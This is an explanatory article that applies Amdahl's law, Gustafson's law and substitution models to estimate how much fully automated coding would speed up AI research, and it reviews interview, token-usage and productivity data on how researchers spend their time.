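# How much faster AI research could go if only its coding were automated

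## How AI research is done and what automating its coding would mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the search for better ways to build, train and test AI models. The most capable models come from a few "frontier" companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose researchers test ideas by writing software and running experiments on large numbers of specialised computer chips. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at these companies, but people still choose research directions and judge the results, and chips are still scarce. Forecasters want to know how much faster research would go if coding became almost instantaneous and nothing else changed, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring much more capable systems sooner.

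### One small project, from idea to decision

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and starts again.

In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models and tools, released SmolLM3, a language model small enough to run on a personal device. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built it. One decision was which kind of attention to use. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words when it processes the next one. In the usual design, multi-head attention, many small units called heads work side by side, and each keeps its own record of the text so far. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one record, which saves memory but might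 make the model worse. The only way to find out is to train both versions and compare them.

The team first chooses this idea over dozens of others. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed the importance of this choice, since a dull topic makes for a dull project however well the team carries it out. Yet choosing seems to take little separate time.

Next the researcher designs the experiment. The two models should differ only in their attention, and they should be much smaller than the final product because a full-size test would cost too much. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The team mostly ran its tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). Since computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens,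 each of these tests takes about a seven-hundredth of the computation of the final run.

The next step is coding. Somebody writes the new attention mechanism into the existing program, prepares the data and tests everything on a tiny scale, where something usually breaks. All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Hugging Face's account mentions 2 a.m. sessions spent on the dataloader, the part of the program that feeds text to the model, and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across several chips.

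Once the code works, the researcher launches the run and waits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the small model needs 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 300 trillion operations a second, would need about 31 hours, and the comparison takes two such runs. Meanwhile, a person or a program has to watch for crashes and for sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Large experiments also take a lot of organising, and one interviewee kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs.

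In Hugging Face's test, grouped-query attention with four groups performed as well as multi-head attention and used much less memory. Before relying on a result like that, a researcher has to consider whether the small models reliably indicate how the large one will perform, and whether a hidden bug has made one method look better than it is. An odd result can lead to a smaller investigation with its own hypothesis, code and runs, so the research loop often contains smaller loops. Finally, the researcher decides whether to adopt the change, test it at a larger scale or drop it.

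### People's time and computing power

The project used people's time for choosing, designing, coding and analysing, and computing power, or compute, for the training runs. A company's experiment compute is the part of its compute that it uses to test ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve customers.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes a typical month at a frontier company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test the code. Ideas that do well are tested in larger runs, and the best are used in the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiment.

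A single team with very fast coding could finish its program early and take the next free slot in the queue for chips. But if every team codes faster, they all reach the queue early and still have to share the same number of chips. Teams can respond by making better use of each run, but faster coding does not by itself give them more runs of the same size.

### The superhuman coder

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition requires that an AI company be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute budget, and that each copy on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. A copy need not "think" 30 times faster to meet this requirement if it wastes less effort.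 They guess that the combined effect of the copies' speed, number and skill would be to make coding as a whole about 100 times faster.

They divide research into experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results). A superhuman coder handles implementation. In the attention project, it would write the new mechanism, look for bugs using tiny models, launch the runs and stop them as soon as something went wrong. The definition does not require it to know whether attention was worth studying, or whether a tie between two small models would hold between two large ones. It also would not eliminate the 31 hours, although better-optimised code could get more work out of each chip.

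In practice, an AI that can automate coding may also be able to do other parts of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to have some research judgement, and they give a 15% chance that the first one will already match, or nearly match, the best human researchers at the whole job. However, two of Owen's interviewees thought that researchers need to know the details of their own code, and one thought that writing it out and noticing every decision along the way was part of doing good research on something new. If they are right, researchers who hand over the coding may have to spend some of the saved time working out what the program does.

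### Four rates that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI has made research "several times faster" can mean very different things, as the attention project shows. Suppose the project takes 40 hours of a researcher's work, divided as follows (the hours are round numbers for illustration), and AI makes the coding ten times faster but changes nothing else.

| Step | Hours before AI tools | Hours with AI coding |
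|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 4 | 4 |
| Designing the experiment | 4 | 4 |
| Writing and debugging code | 20 | 2 |
| Launching and watching the runs | 4 | 4 |
| Analysing the results | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding what to do next | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

The **coding speedup** is how many times faster a given piece of coding gets done with AI than without it. Here it is 10.

**Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output, as if the researcher did everything that many times faster. If every project were like this one, it would be 40 divided by 22, or about 1.8. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to a claim about one of Anthropic's models, defines the same quantity with a thought experiment in which all the employees lose AI but do everything faster, including meetings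 and thinking. The uplift is the speedup at which the company would be indifferent between that arrangement and its current one. This is stricter than asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Some of that work was probably worth doing only because AI made it quick, and a researcher without AI would have skipped it.

The **research speedup** is the factor by which AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the AI R&D progress multiplier. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, using roughly the same compute, the multiplier is 5. They forecast that a superhuman coder would give a multiplier of 5, and guess that it would speed up coding by a factor of 100.

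This rate depends on experiment compute as well as on people, so it normally rises less than researcher uplift. Redwood Research offers a rough formula:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

If people worked twice as fast and also had twice the compute, research would go twice as fast. If they worked 1.8 times as fast with the same compute, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are judgements rather than measurements. Redwood Research finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour exponent, which would put the research speedup between 1.2 and 1.5.

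**Capabilities progress** is the rate at which a company's models improve overall. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of it to better methods and one third to bigger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect. So when coding becomes ten times faster and research 1.4 times faster, capabilities progress becomes about 1.26 times faster.

Confusing these rates can make a moderate claim seem much larger. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff from its model Mythos Preview, but did not make clear what the figure measured. If it meant a fourfold coding speedup, the project above would take 25 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.6. If it meant a fourfold researcher uplift, Redwood Research estimated that research would go about 2.15 times as fast and capabilities would progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research thought the second reading very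 unlikely, but said that if it were true, it would move its forecasts of automated AI research years earlier.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The share of code that AI writes is not a measure of speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI was already generating half of Google's new code early in 2026. In the table above, AI could write all of the code and the researcher would still have 20 hours of other work.

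OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by coding agents for every day of human work. Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments each, although the company's compute had also grown. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

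Even within implementation, the agents' success varied by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI later estimated their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. But the agents improved quickly, and in October they completed, without help, 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

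Capabilities progress had also sped up, at least at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. That doubling reflects everything AI does in the company's research, along with causes other than AI, so it does not measure the effect of faster coding alone.

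Scores on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are an even less direct measure of research speed. Chan and colleagues point out that the benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and ranking research ideas. They add that a good score may not bring a matching gain in productivity once people try to fit the system into their real work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the job into more than sixty tasks, contrasts tuning one small model with coordinating five projects that have no clear criterion of success.

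METR has begun to test models on some of the research work that is hard to check automatically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, which is part of METR's own job. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), even though the same models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. Models learn checkable tasks more easily because a computer can grade millions of attempts automatically, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile.

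Even with a perfect coding score, the time researchers spend on other work would limit the overall speedup. If the coding speedup in the attention project rose from 10 to 100, the 2 hours of coding would fall to 12 minutes, but the researcher's total would only fall from 22 hours to 20.2.

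## Amdahl's law applied to research

The arithmetic of the attention project follows Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of any process when only one part gets faster.

### Deriving the law from a 100-day project

Suppose a researcher needs 100 working days for a project and spends 50 of them writing and debugging code. If only writing and debugging count as coding, the coding share of the researcher's working time, p, is 0.5. An AI system makes coding ten times faster, so the coding speedup, S, is 10. The 50 days of coding shrink to 5, the 50 days of other work remain, and the project takes 55 days. The researcher finishes 100/55, or about 1.82, times as fast.

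The same steps work for any project. Call its original length 1. Before AI, other work takes 1 − p of that time and coding takes p. With AI, other work still takes 1 − p, but coding takes only p/S. Dividing the old length by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/S)

As S grows, p/S shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is the Amdahl cap, the speedup that infinitely fast coding would give if everything else stayed the same.

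| Coding share (p) | Speedup if coding is 10 times faster | Speedup if coding is 100 times faster | Amdahl cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

A tenfold coding speedup removes 90% of coding time, so further speedups can save at most the remaining 10%. In the 100-day project, the tenfold speedup saves 45 days, and instantaneous coding would save only 5 more. After the tenfold speedup, coding takes up 5 of the remaining 55 days, or 9% of the researcher's time. Cutting the other 50 days of work by a tenth, for example by analysing results more efficiently, would save as much time as going from tenfold faster to instantaneous coding.

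The cap is very sensitive to p when p is high. Raising the coding share from 50% to 75% doubles the cap, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured*, a post from August 2026, gives caps of 4, 5 and 10 when the share of work that has to stay human is a quarter, a fifth and a tenth. It adds that published estimates of this share come from studies of how people currently spend their time, but that the cap depends on how much human time the work requires. If a researcher spends 50 days of a 100-day project on work other than coding but could do that work properly in 40, the cap is 2.5 rather than 2.

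Amdahl's law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In the 1960s, some engineers thought that computers could become much faster only by combining many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions in typical production runs went on "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which a machine apparently had to do in sequence. A special-purpose system might halve that share but probably would not cut it to a third of its size. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the speedup from extra processors to between five and seven times.

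Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but its numbers fit the formula. Halving the 40% leaves 20% of the original work, which caps the speedup at 5 times. Cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, which caps the speedup at 7.5 times. Amdahl warned that effort spent on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. He also remarked that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in sequential machines, although nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next. The cap therefore describes a process at one moment, and it rises when somebody finds a faster way to do the part that was not sped up.

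### Several kinds of work at once

With more than two kinds of work, each one takes its share of the original time, divided by its own speedup:

speedup = 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃ + …)

Here w₁ is the first activity's share of the original time, s₁ is the factor by which it becomes faster, and the shares add up to 1. The overall speedup is a weighted harmonic mean of the individual speedups, a kind of average in which the smallest speedups count most. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), a guide to summarising computer performance, recommends this mean when parts run one after another and the total time is what matters. If a process has ten equal parts and one becomes infinitely fast, the harmonic mean rises by only 11%.

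Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster in the 100-day project and the other half of the work 1.5 times faster. Coding then takes 5 days and the other work takes 33.3, so the project takes 38.3 days, a speedup of 2.6. This exceeds the Amdahl cap of 2 because that cap assumes the other work takes as long as before. An observed speedup of 2.6 would therefore be compatible with a cap of 2 from faster coding alone, and testing the cap would first require finding out how much AI had sped up everything else.

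The result also depends on which tasks count as coding, so two people who agree about how the researcher spends each hour can still report different caps on the speedup. In the attention project, writing and debugging took 20 of the 40 hours, and launching and watching the runs took another 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder would do both. If both become ten times faster, the project takes 18.4 hours, compared with 22 if only writing and debugging do, and the cap rises from 2 to 2.5.

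### When the formula holds

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so people can only dispute whether a real process meets its conditions. One condition is that activities don't overlap, but researchers often write code for the next experiment while they wait for the current one to finish. Suppose that in the 100-day project, the researcher does 20 of the 50 days of coding during training runs whose results the project needs anyway. Making coding ten times faster shortens the other 30 days of coding to 3, but the runs still take 20 days. With the 50 days of other work, the project takes 73 days, so the speedup is 1.37 rather than 1.82.

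Predicting when a result will arrive therefore requires the share of time during which coding delays the result. In this example, that share is 30%, although coding takes up 50% of the researcher's working days. It can also be larger than coding's share of the hours worked, for example when a colleague analyses old results while the researcher codes and the next step has to wait for the code.

Another condition is that each project needs as much code as before, and as much of everything else. AI coding can break this condition by creating new work. If the researcher spends 10 extra days reviewing AI-written code, the 100-day project takes 65 days instead of 55, and the speedup falls to 1.54. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a more severe case in chip design, where an agent can produce more candidate designs than engineers and testing tools can check. Fewer changes then pass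 review, even though there are more candidates.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) includes this extra work in a version of Amdahl's law for people who work with AI agents. It models a task as a long series of decisions, a fixed fraction of which are "novel", meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes. A better agent reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the effort. In a simulation with 30% novel decisions, a more capable agent cut the effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task's size.

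Liang acknowledges that the simulation works out the model's consequences but does not test the model. Automatic tests could save people much of the checking, but people would still have to specify the novel decisions, so their effort would grow in proportion to the task. An agent that learned during a task what the person wanted could make human effort grow much more slowly, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. Such learning would matter a great deal in long research projects, where an assistant that had learned from the first month's decisions might need few instructions in the second.

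### Gustafson's reply: larger jobs

People with faster tools often take on larger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, used this observation to explain results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict Amdahl. Sandia ran three physics programs, in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, on a computer with 1,024 processors. For programs of fixed size, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but Sandia measured 1,016 to 1,021.

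The Sandia researchers had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. Scientists with a more powerful computer can simulate a physical system on a finer grid or in more time steps, and they tend to choose whatever problem finishes in an acceptable time. At Sandia, the parallel part of the work grew almost exactly in line with the number of processors, while the sequential part hardly grew at all. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long the enlarged problem would have taken on a single processor. Translated to coding, his formula is

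scaled speedup = (1 − p′) + p′·S

where p′ is the share of time spent on coding *after* the speedup. Suppose that a researcher with AI still spends 50 of every 100 days coding, at ten times the old speed. Without AI, the same code would have taken 500 days, and the other work would still have taken 50. The researcher has done 550 old-style days of work in 100 days, a speedup of 5.5, where Amdahl's law gave 1.82.

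Both numbers are correct, but they describe different jobs. Coding would have taken 500 of those 550 days, so by the old measure the enlarged job was 91% coding. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) gives the general conversion between the two kinds of share. Putting 91% into Amdahl's formula with S = 10 gives 5.5 again. Gustafson's objection is therefore to the assumption that the mix of work stays the same, not to the algebra of Amdahl's law.

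In AI research, ten times as much code may not produce ten times as much knowledge. A finer grid usually makes a physics simulation more accurate, but extra code might either let a researcher test more variants of an idea or go into unnecessary charts. Liang reads Gustafson's law as predicting that people with agents will get through more routine problems, but not necessarily explore more new ones.

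A METR note on changing tasks (2026) separates the volume of work from its value. METR defines "uplift on old tasks" as how much faster people could do the work they did before AI, and "uplift on new tasks" as how much longer their present work would take without AI. The increase in the value of their work should lie between the two. In METR's example, a software engineer divides the day between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (code changes submitted for review), which took five hours each before AI and take one hour with it. METR calculates the value of the work by multiplying the number of documents by the number of pull requests and taking the square root.

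If the engineer works eight hours a day, the best plan before AI is four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. With AI, it is four of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, an uplift of 67%, which is what Amdahl's law gives for p = 0.5 and S = 5. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 200%, which is what Gustafson's formula gives. The value of a day's work rises by 124%, because the engineer produces five times as many pull requests but no more documents.

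Uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor if people do enough "Cadillac tasks", METR's name for things they do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working app in minutes instead of months. Measured by the time the apps would once have taken, his productivity rose enormously. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him.

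Researchers who build AI systems have similar temptations. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, lists code that people there would not have written by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa (2026) thinks some of this code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, so a company that measured output in lines of code could overstate its value.

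Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the increase in the value of the work lies between the two uplifts if people choose their tasks to maximise that value and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. In practice, people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, or code because they enjoy it. METR accepts that the ordering might even reverse. Amdahl's figure is therefore a sensible lower estimate for researchers who use their time well, but the actual gain could be smaller.

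### When researchers can move their time

A more realistic case lies between Amdahl's fixed mix and Gustafson's enlarged job. Researchers write more code because automation makes it easy, and the extra code replaces some of the other work. A researcher might, for example, test twenty variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which three to test. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

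Let C be the amount of code that a researcher produces and W the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Economists often combine two inputs like these with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [(1 − p)·W^ρ + p·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The researcher has a fixed amount of time. With coding S times faster, the possible combinations of code and other work are those for which

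(1 − p)·W + p·C/S = 1

The best combination is the one at which another hour of coding would add exactly as much output as another hour of other work. At that point C is S^σ times as large as W. Substituting this into the two equations gives the formula that Kwa uses:

researcher uplift = [(1 − p) + p·S^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 0, the formula becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/S), which is Amdahl's law. C and W then rise together, because more of one is useless without more of the other. Kwa compares such inputs to left and right shoes.

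If σ is 1, the exponent 1/(σ − 1) is undefined, but the formula has a limit. When σ is very close to 1, S^(σ−1) is approximately 1 + (σ − 1)·ln S, so the logarithm of the uplift approaches p·ln S, and the uplift approaches S^p. This is the Cobb-Douglas case. With p = 0.5, doubling the code makes up for halving the other work, however little of the other work remains.

With a coding share of 50% and a tenfold coding speedup, the results are as follows.

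| σ | Days of coding in every 100 | Code produced | Other work done | Researcher uplift | Cap as S grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 9 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 4.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.31 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50 | 10 times | unchanged | 3.16 | none |

For any σ below 1, there is still a cap, equal to the Amdahl cap raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). When σ is 0.5, this power is 2, so an Amdahl cap of 2 becomes 4. There is no cap when σ is 1 or more, but the gains can still come slowly. In the Cobb-Douglas case with p = 0.5, each doubling of research output requires coding to become four times faster.

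The choice of σ matters more as coding gets faster. With a tenfold coding speedup, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.7 times Amdahl's. With the hundredfold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland guess for a superhuman coder, it is about five times Amdahl's (10 versus 1.98). Existing estimates don't establish which σ to use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the elasticity between AI and human effort in software production at 0.25, while Kwa argues for at least 0.5 between coding and other work at Anthropic.

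The uplift estimate also depends on when the coding share is measured. In the middle row of the table, the researcher spent 50% of the time coding before AI and spends 24% now. Using today's 24% as p in the formula would give an uplift of 1.43 instead of 2.31. When σ is above 1, researchers spend more of their time on coding as it gets faster, so using today's share would overstate the uplift. The share stays the same only in the Cobb-Douglas case. Cunningham (2026) points out in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that σ can be calculated from the coding speedup and the coding shares before and after AI.

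Cunningham also warns against relying on a constant σ when the time savings are large, using the analogy of a machine that turns lead into gold. People would not use gold in place of steel at today's prices, but they would make all sorts of things from it if it became cheap enough, so the ease of substitution depends on the price. Code may instead become harder to substitute for other work as it becomes more abundant. A researcher's first extra code might replace a good deal of careful planning, while the hundredth extra script might replace nothing. A σ estimated from today's coding speedups would then be too high for a superhuman coder.

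### Jones's model of bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies similar mathematics to research in general. He divides research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. In his model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget on people and machines in whatever way brings the fastest progress. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how good they are at those tasks, and how severe the bottlenecks between tasks are.

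Jones measures the strength of the bottlenecks with a parameter θ, where σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. When machines improve greatly at the tasks they already do, his result has the same form as the uplift formula above, except that p is the share of the research budget spent on machines instead of a share of time. In the United States and other rich countries, people account for roughly two thirds of research spending, so Jones sets the machine share at one third. With θ at −1, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes and other equipment stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

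Jones also describes Amdahl's law as the case in which θ is −1, which seems to conflict with the table above, where it is the case in which σ is 0. The two descriptions differ in whether people can reallocate their time or money. If θ is −1 in the 100-day project and the researcher keeps spending half the time on coding, code output rises tenfold and other work does not change. The uplift is then the harmonic mean of 10 and 1, which is 1.82, the same as Amdahl's figure. If the researcher moves some time from coding to other work, the uplift rises to 2.31. Jones's laboratories can reallocate their money in the same way, so his results for θ = −1 correspond to the middle row of the table.

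Jones's evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams. Jones argues that the same principle applies to machines, but the estimates provide little direct evidence about whether code can replace judgement at an AI company.

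He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes improved on human sight by huge factors without speeding up whole sciences to match. These historical examples make very weak bottlenecks implausible, though they can't show whether σ is 0.5 or 0.2.

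In Jones's model, research usually speeds up more when machines take over more tasks than when they become extremely good at a few. Suppose people now do half of all research tasks, machines account for a third of spending and θ is −1. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they took over 90% of those tasks, it would be 225 times as fast. To make progress 10 times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at them.

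In the 100-day project, too, speeding up more of the work helps more than making coding even faster. Under Amdahl's law, going from a tenfold coding speedup to an infinite one raises the uplift from 1.82 to 2, while a tenfold speedup on 75% of the work rather than 50% would raise it to 3.08. With σ at 0.5, infinitely fast coding would give 4, and the broader tenfold speedup would give 4.2. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and smaller ones where experiments take up much of the effort. AI research has features of both, since its researchers work almost entirely on computers but need chips to test their ideas.

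## How much of researchers' time is spent coding

The Amdahl cap depends only on p, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI tools mattered. The usual estimate is about half, which gives a cap of 2. This estimate comes from a few interviews and informal guesses. AI companies have recently begun to publish detailed records of what their coding agents do, but those records don't measure p.

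### Estimates from researchers' own accounts

An early source for the figure of one half is a set of eight one-hour interviews that Owen published in August 2024 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Owen first asked participants about their daily work and what AI might automate in the next five years, then showed them two test tasks for AI agents. In one, the agent has to replace the attention mechanism in an existing model with a "sparse" version, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier ones, then train the model a little further and report how well it performs. In the other, it has to find a timing error in code that runs on Nvidia's chips.

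Two participants expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Their accounts of how they spent their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their current work. Six participants thought that agents that could solve the two test tasks would significantly automate AI R&D, and some of their accounts implied that such agents could do the work that takes up about half of researchers' hours.

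Owen inferred these figures from conversation, and suggests measuring the time directly as a next step. The figures also describe the work that capable agents might take over, which is slightly different from coding. To complete the sparse-attention task, an agent must train and evaluate a model as well as write code. A researcher's coding time might also include difficult work that the agent could not do.

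The participants had very different jobs. Three worked at large AI companies or had recently left them, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen found them through their publications, existing professional contacts and referrals. The more senior ones spent less time on engineering because they managed other people, and one said that almost everybody in AI who doesn't do engineering manages somebody who does. Two described organising large training runs as a serious job in itself, while those who ran small experiments barely mentioned it. An average over eight such people would be a poor guide to how time is spent at a frontier company, even if each had recorded their own time accurately.

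One of the sceptical participants called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. That gain would save between 17% and 33% of working hours, but the share of time spent coding could be much higher. By Amdahl's law, somebody who spends half their time coding would get the same gain if coding became 1.5 to 3 times faster. The optimists and the sceptics may therefore have agreed about how much of their work was coding but disagreed about how good AI would become at it.

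Kwa also used 50% in 2026, when calculating how much coding agents had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. He describes the figure as roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but says he is substantially uncertain about it and that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The cap would be 1.67 if the true share were 40%, and 2.5 if it were 60%.

Owen's interviews and Kwa's colleagues gave the same number, which is mildly reassuring, but both rely on people's impressions of their own or others' work, and such impressions can be badly wrong. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. People who can't tell whether they have sped up or slowed down could easily be ten or twenty percentage points out about how they spend a week.

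### What OpenAI's agents spend their output on

A more careful estimate would start with a list of everything researchers do. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions are too general for this purpose. The closest occupation to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, and one of them, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could cover nearly the whole job.

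In June 2026 Epoch AI therefore proposed a list for AI R&D alone, with more than sixty tasks compiled from earlier studies and brainstorming. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divided work that requires research judgement especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. The tasks fall into six groups that follow the research process, and only some of these groups involve much coding.

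| Group | What it covers | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | No |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Mostly not |
| Build | Code and datasets | Yes |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Depends on the definition |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and other people's work | Mostly not, though it needs scripts |
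| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | No |

The list alone can't show what share of researchers' time goes to coding, because Epoch AI's post doesn't include the hours spent on each task. If a third of the tasks involved writing code, they could take up a tenth of a researcher's week or most of it. Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). It based the ratings on its own judgement and describes them as quite subjective.

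OpenAI has used the list to sort the output of the coding agents in its research organisation. It measured what share of the agents' output, counted in tokens (small units of text), went to each kind of work. According to OpenAI, the largest category in January 2026 was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

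The shares of an agent's output that go to coding and planning depend on how many words each task needs and how often people delegate it. These figures therefore don't show that coding takes up most of the effort in AI research and planning almost none. For example, a decision to abandon a research direction may take a person two days of thought and fit into one sentence, while a routine change to a large program may fill many pages.

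Suppose a researcher spends an hour deciding which of two datasets to pursue and another hour giving agents coding instructions and checking their work. The agents write 50,000 tokens of notes for the decision and 5 million tokens while coding. Coding accounts for 99% of the tokens but 50% of the researcher's time. If the researcher has three more agents attempt the same coding problem and keeps the best result, the coding tokens quadruple, but the researcher's time might hardly change.

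Agents also use tokens on failed attempts, so work they often fail at, such as writing inference code, could make up a large share of their output while saving people little time.

Token use doesn't measure hours worked, because it has grown far more than anyone's working week. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Employees in legal roles generated 13 times as many.

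The totals also give most weight to the heaviest users. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and a person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the bill for some researchers had reached $23,000 a day. If those heavy users mostly write infrastructure code, that code will dominate the total even if it takes up little of the average researcher's week.

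Measuring how long agents run has similar problems. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means that agents account for about 76% of combined human and agent hours. That percentage would rise if everyone left an extra agent running overnight, whatever the agent did.

A better method would be to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task an agent completes. OpenAI already makes such estimates to sort tasks by difficulty. But the total would still describe today's tasks, including many that nobody would have done by hand. In the enlarged version of the 100-day project that illustrated Gustafson's reply, coding made up 91% of the work by this measure. Using that figure as the coding share from before AI would give a cap of 11, when the correct cap for the old mix of work was 2.

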